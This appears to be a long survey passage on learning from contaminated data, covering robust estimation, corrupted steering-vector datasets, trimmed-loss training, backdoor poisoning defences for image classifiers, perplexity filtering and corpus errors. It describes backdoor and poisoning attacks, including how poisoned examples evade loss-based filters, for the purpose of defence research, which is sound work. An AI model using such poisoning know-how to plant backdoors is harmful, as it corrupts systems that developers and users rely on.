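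Estimating the spread from contaminated data is possible but takes more points. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues recover the distribution to within order ε log^(3/2)(1/ε) in total variation, from a sample of order d²/ε². In 10,000 dimensions the covariance matrix has about 50 million separate entries, and at ε = 1% the formula gives a trillion points. Knowing something about the covariance can reduce the number of points needed. Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, consider Gaussian data in which less than 1/32 of the points are contaminated and the covariance belongs to a known family. A small family reduces the error from having too little data, but the error from contamination remains at least of order ε.

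The original filter also requires ε as an input. An analyst who doesn't know ε can run the filter with a series of guesses and use the data to choose among the answers, which increases the error by a constant factor.

The fraction of bad data must also be well below one half. Many later algorithms gradually reduce the weights of suspicious points, searching for the weights that make the largest variance as small as possible. Oliveira and colleagues report that if the algorithm is allowed to discard less than a third of the total weight, any weights at which the search gets stuck are still nearly optimal. Above a third, the search can get stuck arbitrarily far from the best answer. All four methods they tested in simulations showed this threshold.

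### Computational limits

Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another efficient method in the same year, in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016). It first removes the extreme outliers, so that the remaining ones can add only a limited amount of variance in total. In our example, 1% of the points at distance 100 add about 100 units of variance, spread across 10,000 directions. In the 5,000 directions with the least variance, the excess is therefore at most about 0.02 per direction. The plain mean is accurate in those directions, so the algorithm uses it there. It then projects the data onto the other 5,000 directions and repeats the procedure, halving the number of directions about 13 times in all.

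The errors from these rounds accumulate, so the guarantee contains an extra factor of √log d, which is about 3 for 10,000 dimensions. But the method covers more clean distributions, including some with much thicker tails than a Gaussian. Both 2016 methods run in a practical amount of time and come close to the accuracy of the Tukey median, but neither quite matches it under strong contamination.

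In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave evidence that the remaining gap is unavoidable. They studied algorithms that can't see individual data points and can only request averages of functions of the data, which they receive with a small error. Most known learning algorithms, including the filter, can work this way. For Gaussian data under strong contamination, any such algorithm needs more than polynomial time to improve on an error of order ε√log(1/ε). The result doesn't cover algorithms that examine individual points, which might escape this limit.

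The table compares the best possible error with the best error practical algorithms have achieved, using results from Diakonikolas and Kane and from Oliveira and colleagues. Errors are in units of the largest standard deviation of the clean data and leave out constants and sampling error.

| Clean data and adversary | Best possible | Known efficient methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance, Huber contamination | ε | ε |
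| Gaussian, known covariance, strong contamination | ε | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Bounded variance only, strong contamination | √ε | √ε |
| Bounded fourth moments, unknown covariance, strong contamination | ε^(3/4) | √ε |

For Gaussian data under strong contamination with ε = 1%, the gap between the error efficient algorithms can achieve and the lowest possible error is a factor of about 2. The gap disappears under Huber contamination, which models web poisoning more closely, so it comes from the adversary's ability to delete good data. Both results assume Gaussian data, and web text is far from Gaussian.

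In the last row, the gap at ε = 1% is a factor of about 3 (0.03 against 0.1), and it widens as ε falls. Oliveira and colleagues cite statistical-query bounds which suggest that no efficient algorithm of this type can close the gap with fewer than about d² data points. Sum-of-squares methods are slower but reach the best possible rate. They need far more data and stronger assumptions about the clean data.

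### Robust means inside a language model

Contrastive steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it, and depends directly on high-dimensional means. A developer collects prompts, each with one response that shows some behaviour and one that doesn't. The model processes both, and the developer records its activations at one layer as vectors. The steering vector is the mean for responses with the behaviour minus the mean for responses without it. Adding this vector to the activations later strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

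In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 40% of the response pairs used to compute a steering vector, then measured how strongly steering changed the model's preference between two answers. They tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviours, including power seeking, survival instinct and resistance to correction. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing it.

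They tried three kinds of corruption, and the effect of each on the steering vector is easy to predict. Let D be the clean steering vector and ε the corrupted fraction of the pairs.

| Corruption | Expected steering vector |
|---|---|
| Random strings of characters replace both responses | about (1−ε)D |
| The two responses swap labels | (1−2ε)D |
| Pairs for another behaviour, with vector D′, replace the originals | (1−ε)D + εD′ |

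Random text and swapped labels shorten the vector but do not change its direction. Consistent with this, Anderson and colleagues found that random text had little effect on steering, while swapped labels weakened it noticeably once they exceeded about 20% of the pairs. At 20%, the formula predicts that the vector loses 40% of its length. A developer who can adjust the strength of steering could undo most of this damage.

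Corrupting the data with pairs for another behaviour changes the steering vector's direction as well as shortening it. When the two behaviours' steering vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, this corruption usually weakened the intended behaviour and strengthened the unwanted one, though in some cases on the two larger models the unwanted behaviour did not increase.

Steering mostly withstood all three kinds of corruption when they affected 10–20% of the pairs. Random text pulls both means towards the same point, so much of its effect cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. A pair with swapped labels cancels, on average, only one good pair. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the intended behaviour and general ability could miss the unwanted behaviour.

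Anderson and colleagues then replaced the two ordinary means with a robust estimator by Lee and Valiant. It uses the sample mean to locate the central part of the data, reduces the weight of points outside that part according to their distance, and averages again. This changed almost nothing on clean data. With up to 30% of the data corrupted by random text, steering the 3-billion-parameter model was indistinguishable from steering it with clean examples. The estimator also restored most of the steering strength lost to swapped labels, except at 40% corruption, and largely reversed the effect of injecting an opposed behaviour.

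The robust estimator was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. For example, the steering vectors for wealth seeking and power seeking have a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same direction. When the researchers added power-seeking examples to the wealth-seeking data, the robust estimate pointed further towards power seeking than the ordinary one did, because the estimator had reduced the weight of wealth-seeking examples and kept the power-seeking ones. In most cases with similar behaviours, the estimator still reduced the injected behaviour, but it often slightly weakened the intended one too.

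Other robust estimators helped much less. Median-of-means, pruning each coordinate, and quantum entropy scoring mostly gave nearly the same vector as the ordinary means. Quantum entropy scoring, which is designed to find and remove outliers, often found none.

Anderson and colleagues suggest two reasons: activations are not Gaussian, and there are more dimensions than examples. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and 10% corruption, a guarantee that requires d/ε² points would need about 410,000 examples, but the researchers had only 800. In a sample that small, even clean Gaussian data with a true variance of 1 in every direction would show a variance of about 10 in the direction where it varied most, so extra variance from outliers is hard to notice. A shortage of data is not the whole explanation, though, because when the researchers repeated some of the tests with 8,068 training examples, corruption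 did about as much damage as before, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still repaired only part of it.

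## Can a model be trained while ignoring its worst-fitting examples?

A model's loss on a training example is a single number that measures how badly the model fits that example, however many dimensions the example has. For a language model, the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. We can trim a list of losses much as we trim a list of readings, except that only the large values are suspicious. The usual procedure is to fit a model to all the data, keep the fraction of examples with the smallest losses, refit the model to those, and repeat.

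This procedure tries to minimise the trimmed loss. Let f(θ, s) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on example s, and let α be the fraction of examples to keep. Training then chooses both the parameters and a set S of αn examples to solve

min over θ and S of Σ f(θ, sᵢ), summing over the examples in S.

If α is at most 1−ε, S can leave out every bad example without anyone identifying them in advance. But the method relies on bad examples fitting worse than good ones.

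### Seven points and two centres

K-means summarises unlabelled points with k centres, placed to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. That squared distance is the point's loss. For the points 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, the best two centres are 2 and 10, with a total loss of 4.

If a bad point is added at 40, keeping one centre for each group puts that point in the right-hand group and raises the total loss to 679. Ordinary k-means reaches a lower total loss of 100 by placing one centre at 40, for the bad point alone, and the other at 6, for all six good points.

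Suppose that we trim one point of the seven in each round. The result depends on where we start.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with centres 1 and 11 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 841 |
| Loss with centres 6 and 40 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 0 |

If we start with centres at 1 and 11, trimming discards the 40, and refitting gives the correct centres, 2 and 10. If we start from the ordinary k-means solution, the 40 has a loss of zero, and the worst-fitting points are 1 and 11. Discarding the 1 moves the first centre to 7, which makes the loss at 1 even larger, so every later round discards it again. The procedure therefore stays at a trimmed loss of 70, although a loss of 4 is possible.

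Running it from many starting points and keeping the solution with the lowest trimmed loss solves this small problem, but in large problems nobody can be sure they have found the best solution.

### Why the exact problem is hard

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 examples from 100. Menickelly and Wild (2018), in *Robust Learning of Trimmed Estimators via Manifold Sampling*, point out that the trimmed objective can have several valleys, with kinks between them, even if each example's loss is smooth and has a single valley. For instance, if one centre c is fitted to points at 0 and 10 and only the closer point is kept, the objective is the smaller of c² and (c−10)². It has valleys at 0 and 10 and a kink at 5, where the kept point changes.

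Maurer, Paudice and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization* that trimmed k-means is NP-hard even with a single centre. Without trimming, the best single centre is just the mean.

Heuristics can fail as the dimension grows. Menickelly and Wild corrupted 40% of the points in synthetic regression problems and tested a popular heuristic that labels 40% of the points as outliers. It found every outlier in 5 and 10 dimensions, but only about two thirds in 20. In 100 dimensions it found 44%, compared with the 40% that random labelling would have found. Their method found all the outliers in every case, though it can't certify that its solution is the best one.

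### A guarantee for unlabelled data

Maurer and colleagues study a more general objective, the L-statistic. It sorts the losses from smallest to largest and takes a weighted average in which a larger loss never gets more weight than a smaller one, and losses beyond a cut-off get zero weight. Trimmed loss is the case where every example before the cut-off has equal weight. Their theory covers k-means, principal subspace analysis (finding the line or plane closest to the data) and sparse coding (describing each point as a combination of a few learned patterns).

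They also give a condition under which a model trained on contaminated data has a bounded error on clean data. Let F(r) be the share of all the training data whose loss under a given model is at most r, and let F*(r) be the same share among the clean data alone. Suppose there is a good model G, a small loss r* and a number β below 1−ε such that every bad model B satisfies

F_B(r) < β F*_G(r) for every r up to r*.

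A model B is bad if its average loss on clean data exceeds that of the good model G by more than a tolerance δ. Clean data make up a share 1−ε of the mixture, so F_G(r) is at least (1−ε)F*_G(r), which is more than F_B(r). G therefore has more data within every small distance r than any bad model, so each of G's smallest losses is below B's loss of the same rank. If the analyst keeps a share of the data no larger than F_G(r*), G has a lower trimmed loss than every bad model, and the model with the lowest trimmed loss is at most δ worse than G on clean data. With a finite sample, this holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows.

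The condition rules out tightly concentrated bad data. Suppose 70% of the points are clean and spread around 0, and the other 30% all lie at 100. A centre at 100 fits 30% of the data perfectly, which violates the condition. An analyst who kept 30% of the data or less would choose that centre, with a trimmed loss of zero. An analyst who kept 70% would still find the clean group, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

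Maurer and colleagues tested the method on contamination that suits it. One dataset contained 1,000 images of sneakers, 1,000 of trousers and 2,000 of other clothing. Trimmed k-means with two centres, keeping half the data, recovered a recognisable sneaker and pair of trousers, while the other items blurred the centres from ordinary k-means.

They also ran the method with only two centres on three equally large clean clusters, keeping 60% of the points. It found two of the true centres, whereas ordinary k-means placed one centre between two clusters. Trimming therefore described two thirds of the data better, but it left out the third cluster entirely.

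### Iterative trimming in neural networks

Shen and Sanghavi (2018) applied the fit-and-trim procedure to neural networks in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*. In four settings, they had noticed that networks were more accurate on clean examples than on bad ones early in training. A network can eventually fit the bad examples too, so for the image classifiers they stopped the first few rounds of training early and ranked the examples at that point.

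For linear models in which only the responses are bad, the distance to the true parameters provably at least halves in each round, apart from an error caused by noise. This requires a high enough share of clean data and an α below that share. More data do not remove the error from noise, so the method never converges exactly to the true parameters.

The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly. They had changed some of the training labels. Where the errors are systematic, all the mislabelled images of one class have the same wrong label.

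| Wrong labels | Trained on everything | Iterative trimming | Trained on the clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, systematic | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| 50%, random | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| 10%, random | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |

For these tests, Shen and Sanghavi set α five percentage points below the true share of clean examples, which a developer would not normally know. Trimming too much can be worse than not trimming at all. On a small set of handwritten digits with 30% clean labels and 70% random ones, training on everything gave 80.9% accuracy, while keeping only 15% of the examples gave 68.0%.

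In another experiment, without labels, a generative network learnt to draw digits from a mixture of 70% digits and 30% pictures of clothing. The procedure recovered 78% of the digit images after one round and 97% after five.

The final experiment tested the defence against a backdoor attack. The target class contained 250 added watermarked images from another class, and the defence discarded 2% of the training set in each round. The attack success rate, measured with one prediction per test image, fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%. Without early stopping, the defence performed poorly.

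### Filtering gradients instead of losses

An example with a small loss can still have a large effect on the model's parameters. In linear regression with input x, response y and parameters w, the gradient is the input multiplied by the error, x(w·x − y). An error of 1 at an input of size 10 gives as large a gradient as an error of 10 at an input of size 1, but its squared loss is a hundred times smaller.

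*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the high-dimensional filter to gradients. Sever trains the model normally, filters the examples by their gradients at the final parameters, and retrains on the rest. If the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the method ends at parameters where the average clean gradient is at most of order σ√ε, apart from the optimiser's own error. This gradient would be zero at a minimum of the clean loss. The bound does not depend on the dimension and also holds for neural networks, but a small gradient does not guarantee a good model unless the loss has a single valley.

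The experiments used linear models. In a spam classification task with 4,137 training emails, the error was 3% without contamination. Adding 1% outliers raised it to at most 7.3% with Sever, and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with the other defences under their worst attacks. In a task predicting the activity of drug molecules from data with 10% outliers, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever, 1.51 to 2.33 with the alternatives, and 1.23 without contamination.

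Discarding the examples with the largest losses is a simpler defence than Sever, but it can fail even when there are few outliers. On synthetic data, an attack with 1.5% outliers pushed its error above 30%, while Sever's error stayed close to the 5.8% measured without outliers. The outliers had ordinary losses under the model they had helped to train, so discarding high-loss examples mostly removed good ones. On the regression tasks, most of the simpler defences did worse than removing nothing.

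Sever cannot detect an outlier that the model fits perfectly, because the outlier's gradient is zero. With 3% contamination, 6 of 48 attacks on the spam filter left much larger errors after two rounds of filtering. Some outliers were correctly classified until Sever had removed others, so it took a third round to expose them. If a large network has learnt a backdoor completely, the poisoned examples will have gradients near zero and may not stand out in any later round.

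### Rare examples also fit badly

Some good examples fit badly because the training data contain few others like them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. A subpopulation that appears only once in a sample of n examples may make up about 1/n of all future cases, which makes it worth learning, or it may be so rare that it will practically never appear again. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a model must memorise both kinds of example to learn the useful ones.

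The cost of leaving out such an example is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. If p is a subpopulation's frequency, and E is an average over all subpopulations, this is

τ = E[p²(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹].

Feldman calculates how much error results from not fitting rare examples when n = 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations. The subpopulations follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model does not fit adds at least about 0.47/n to the expected error. With ten equally common classes, fitting none of them adds about 7 percentage points to an error rate that could have been about 15%.

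The same argument applies to some labels that may be wrong. If only one example of a subpopulation exists and its label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best policy is to learn that label. *SoK* (2023) concludes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the training images. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with the models trained without it. An image's memorisation score is the increase in the probability that a model gives it its dataset label when the image is included in training. About 32% of the images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training set reduced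 test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

The removed images included mislabelled ones, so on ImageNet the rare examples helped more than the errors among them hurt. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the test set, that each depended strongly on just one training image. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors may reduce performance when a dataset contains many of them.

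Iterative trimming is particularly likely to keep discarding these examples. A high memorisation score means that the model usually gets the example wrong unless it trains on it. Once trimming has discarded such an example, its loss stays high, so the next round discards it again, as happened to the point at 1 in the k-means example.

### Poison that fits too well

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found the opposite of what Shen and Sanghavi had seen. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks and compared the average loss on poisoned and clean images during training. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between cats and dogs. Discarding the examples with the largest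 losses would therefore have removed difficult clean images and kept the poisoned ones.

The amount of poison may explain much of the disagreement. Shen and Sanghavi used 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set, while Li and colleagues used 5,000 and also report that the loss on poisoned images falls faster at higher poisoning rates. If the amount of poison does explain the disagreement, then at some intermediate amount poisoned images should have ordinary losses and could not be identified by their loss.

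Simply deleting the examples with the lowest early losses does not work either. Some poisoned images still have high losses, and Li and colleagues note that several powerful attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. They therefore use low loss to find a sample of the poison, and then train the model against it:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, train normally on any example whose loss is above 0.5, but push the loss back up if it falls below. Clean examples tend to stay near 0.5, while the poisoned ones fall through.
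2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest losses.
3. Continue normal training on the other 99%, while adjusting the model to increase its loss on the 1%.

The last step can remove a backdoor even though most of the poison is still in the training set, because all the poisoned examples link the same trigger to the same class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, again with one prediction per image. Average clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for undefended models. The most resistant attack succeeded 29.8% of the time. On a dataset with no poison, the procedure reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4%.

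These results are for image classifiers that see the same labelled examples many times. A language model may see most of its pretraining text only about once, so there is less chance to compare how quickly it learns different documents. Web text also contains a lot of harmless repetition, such as licences and cookie notices, which a model learns quickly too. Flagging text with a low loss would catch these along with any repetitive poison.

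### Perplexity filters as trimming rules

Developers can trim a pretraining corpus before training starts by filtering documents by perplexity. They run each document through a reference model, often a small one trained on text they trust, and discard it if the model's loss is too high. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an average loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20. Quality filters that score documents by their resemblance to a chosen collection work similarly.

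Since the reference model is fixed, repeating poison in the corpus can't lower the poison's perplexity, as it can in iterative trimming. The filter may catch poison that contains long stretches of gibberish, but there is no reason to expect it to catch poison in fluent, conventional prose.

The filter discards a larger share of good text when that text is unlike the reference collection. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 10,000 garbled pages and 10,000 good pages in a rare dialect, and the reference model fits both groups worse than anything else. A filter that discards the worst 10% removes both groups entirely, along with 80,000 of the 980,000 standard pages, or about 8%. Losing the dialect would barely change the trained model's average test score. The same can happen to a specialised subject with unusual vocabulary.

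Discarding rare examples may also harm the model outside the discarded contexts, because *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising such examples can help a model handle new combinations of what they contain. A developer could reduce the damage by setting a separate cut-off for each language or subject, but would first have to identify the groups, and a more lenient cut-off for a small group would also let through more of its garbled or poisoned pages.

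Perplexity filtering does little to remove isolated factual errors. Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 3, and someone changes one digit of a date, which adds 7 to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by 0.007, and the perplexity rises from 20.1 to 20.2. If the reference model's training data didn't include the correct date, the true digit may have as high a loss as the false one.

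## What do generative models learn from a corpus full of ordinary errors?

Because filters miss most isolated factual errors, the training data will often contain several incompatible versions of the same fact. Suppose 40% of the mentions of a battle's date on web pages are correct, and the rest are split evenly among 20 wrong dates, at 3% each. The contamination rate within this context is 60%, however clean the rest of the corpus is.

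A model that matches the corpus gives the correct date a probability of 40%. If we sample its answer from these probabilities, it is wrong 60% of the time. If we always take the most probable answer, it is right every time, because each wrong date has a probability of only 3%. But if all the wrong mentions agree on one date, that date has a probability of 60%, and the most probable answer is always wrong.

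Developers can choose a point between these two ways of answering by setting a temperature, T. Before drawing an answer, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature near 0 almost always gives the most probable answer.

| How the wrong 60% divides | Correct at T = 1 | Correct at T = 0.5 | Most probable answer |
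|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dates at 3% | 40% | 90% | right |
| One date at 30%, ten at 3% | 40% | 62% | right |
| One date at 45%, five at 3% | 40% | 44% | wrong |
| One date at 60% | 40% | 31% | wrong |

The most probable answer becomes wrong once more than two thirds of the errors give the same date. If the errors are instead divided evenly among 20 dates, the most probable answer is still right when only 5% of mentions are correct, because each wrong date gets only 4.75% of mentions. This doesn't contradict the limit of one half on the breakdown point, which applies when the bad data can imitate the good data.

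*Transcendence* (2024) describes low-temperature sampling as an implicit majority vote, and proves that a model trained on a single expert who makes mistakes uniformly at random can outperform that expert. It also trained a model on chess games by players below a certain rating. The model played better than all of them, but only at low temperatures. A majority vote can only correct an error if the corpus covers the same fact several times, so if it mentions the battle only once, the model has a 60% chance of learning the wrong date.

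### Errors that agree and errors that don't

The example assumes that a model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

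The largest of the main models had 86 million parameters. When it always chose the most probable next token, it solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would solve every problem after training on random errors, because the correct answer would have half the probability and the different errors would split the other half. These models were too weak to do that, and never solved a multi-step arithmetic problem.

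To find out whether training also favours correct answers beyond their frequency, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could produce and measured

P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all wrong solutions].

A model that reproduces the corpus scores exactly 50%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with consistent ones. The second score fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on this corpus, but on a second corpus a preference appeared at 12 million parameters.

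Researchers more often compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can mislead. If a model gives the correct answer 50% probability and divides the rest among 12 errors, the correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model has only copied frequencies. The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on this test, and the revision withdraws several of the earlier claims. For example, when each type of problem had two false rules instead of one, the correct answer won 79% of comparisons instead of 47%, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%.

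Training amplified consistent errors when they outnumbered correct solutions. When these errors made up 60% of the solutions in the corpus, the false solution scored better than the correct one in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, it scored better in 90%. Random errors did less damage. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had 36% of the total probability, compared with 20% in the corpus.

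Errors can also vary according to a pattern. In another experiment, a digit in each problem determined which of about ten errors appeared in the corpus. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell to 43–45%, compared with 54–57% for random errors. The models may have been less certain of the arithmetic rather than have adopted the false pattern, because in the 474-million-parameter model the correct answer was still more probable than the error that the digit selected.

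The models did favour correct solutions over those produced by one consistent rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each solution. The correct share at 86 million parameters was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for the exception. The results also come mainly from artificial mathematics, and the largest model is small by current standards. But a test on Wikipedia paragraphs agreed with the main finding. When all the names in half the paragraphs were replaced according to one fixed list, such as "Japan" for "France", the models showed no preference for the true version.

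### Random tokens and toxic text

Errors about a fact compete with the truth in the same context, but random noise usually appears in different contexts. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* found that such noise matters little. The experiment used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 8 billion tokens of web text. The researchers added uniformly random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, then measured the loss on clean text.

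With 5% noise, the loss on clean text rose by about 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. Part of this small increase occurred because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on noisier data saw less clean text. The difference was smaller between models that had trained on equal amounts of clean text.

Noise can still harm a model whose loss on clean text is low. The researchers also used the models' internal representations to classify texts in four standard tasks. With a linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and between 71.1% and 71.3% for the models trained on uniform noise. Accuracy fell to 69.8% when the noise came mostly from a narrow band of about 2,000 of the 50,256 possible tokens, even though the loss on clean text was lower than with the same amount of uniform noise. The difference disappeared when the classifier was a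 small neural network, which suggests that the useful information was still there but harder for a linear classifier to extract.

Toxic text, unlike random tokens, has many patterns a model can learn, and learning them may help a developer suppress them later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including activation steering and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

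The table shows the average toxicity of the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary web text, where higher loss means more damage to general ability.

| Pretraining data | Correction | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 2.73 |
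| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 2.85 |

Training on toxic data made the model more toxic before correction but less toxic after it. The last two rows give the fairest comparison for steering because their losses are about the same. Toxic data helped ordinary fine-tuning on good examples much less, lowering toxicity only from 39.3 to 37.6. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% toxic data and rose with more, though it stayed below that of the model trained on clean data.

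Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly. Linear classifiers recognised toxic text slightly better when they read the activations of the model trained with 25% toxic data. A steering vector that captures toxicity more cleanly should interfere less with the model's other abilities. In a separate test, they searched for prompts that would make the models produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the search succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the model trained with 10% toxic data and on 46% for the model trained without it. Without steering, it succeeded on about 80% for both.

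All these corrections require the developer to know which behaviour to remove and to have examples of it. They cannot fix an error the developer has not noticed, such as a wrong date for a battle in the corpus.

### Using corrupted data only where it does no harm

Image generators can learn from bad data without copying its faults. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise that has been added to images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, determining the overall layout at high noise levels and the fine detail at low ones.

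*Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) showed that a diffusion model can learn what clean images look like from corrupted images alone. For example, if every training image has missing pixels, the method deletes a few more and trains the network to restore those. The network's input doesn't show which gaps will be scored, so the network has to learn to fill all of them. The method requires knowing how the corruption works.

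Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, removed this requirement by using bad images only at some noise levels. A blurred photograph differs from a sharp one mainly in fine detail, and noise hides fine detail first. After enough noise, the two look alike, so the blurred one can help to teach the layout. The researchers prove that if two distributions lie within a region of diameter D, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ reduces the total variation distance between them to at most

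D/(2σ)

times its original value. For D = 1 and σ = 5, that is a tenth.

The bound is loose for real images. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1, D is about 55, so the bound guarantees no reduction until σ exceeds about 28. In practice, the researchers train a classifier to tell good images from bad ones at each noise level, and use a bad image only above the level at which the classifier can no longer tell the difference.

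They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the images heavily blurred, and scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Training on everything gave a score of 45.3, and training on only the clean 10% gave 8.8. Using the blurred images only at high noise levels gave 6.2. The blurred images therefore did great harm when the model treated them like clean ones, but restricting them to high noise levels made them useful.

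Data from the wrong subject can help at low noise levels, because small patches of different subjects look alike. Daras and colleagues improved the FID of a dog picture generator from 12.1 to 8.9 by adding cat pictures at low noise levels. In a larger test, they trained a text-to-image model on four datasets, one of which contained pictures from an outdated image generator. Restricting that dataset to high noise levels improved the FID from 12.4 to 10.6. Fine-tuning on the best images instead gave a slightly better FID of 10.3 but less varied pictures.

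The method works less well on corruptions such as colour shifts and fog, because they affect large features, which remain visible until the noise has hidden almost everything. Even when a corruption is well understood, corrupted images are less useful for training than clean ones. *How much is a noisy image worth?* (2024) compared two CIFAR-10 models, one trained on 90% of the clean images and the other on 30% clean images and 70% with mild Gaussian noise. The first had the better FID (2.07 compared with 2.42), so for every 30 clean images, adding 70 noisy ones helped less than adding 60 clean ones.

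*Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to diffusion models that generate text, and finds that text behaves differently from images. In these models, "noise" usually means hiding tokens behind a mask. A single visible technical term can reveal that a passage comes from a medical journal, so texts from different fields remain distinguishable until almost every token is hidden. The paper therefore uses text from a related field only at low noise levels, where the visible words already show which field the passage belongs to. The extra text can then teach grammar and spelling without changing the subject.

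Their analysis uses the same weighting as r(x), with a partly masked passage as the context. The chance of generating a passage from the wrong field is

λC/(1−λ),

where λ is the share of related text in the mixture at low noise levels, and C is the average probability that an ideal classifier gives to the intended field when it sees masked text from the other one. If λ is one half and C is 1%, about 1% of the generated passages come from the wrong field. On five pairs of datasets, the method did at least as well as fine-tuning or simple mixing. With only 197 examples of a protein family, it almost doubled the proportion of generated proteins that were new, able to fold and members of the family, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

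All these methods need some way to tell good data from bad, such as a small trusted collection or a quality score, so that a developer can choose what to learn from each source. When otherwise similar web pages give contradictory dates, the contradiction doesn't show which pages to trust.

### A game with no trusted examples

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) also uses a game to study what a learner can achieve with unlimited data but no trusted examples. An adversary and a generator both know a list of candidate languages, where each language is an infinite set of strings and the list may also be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one language, K, and reveals its strings one by one in any order. After each string, the generator must produce a string that has not yet appeared. It succeeds if, after some finite number of rounds, everything it produces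 belongs to K.

For example, let the strings be the positive whole numbers. One candidate language contains all of them, and for every number k there is another that omits only k. No finite number of examples can prove that nothing is missing, and an adversary can use this to prevent any learner from settling on the correct language. But a generator can name an unseen number larger than the number of rounds so far. If K omits 1,000, the generator makes no mistakes from round 1,000 onwards.

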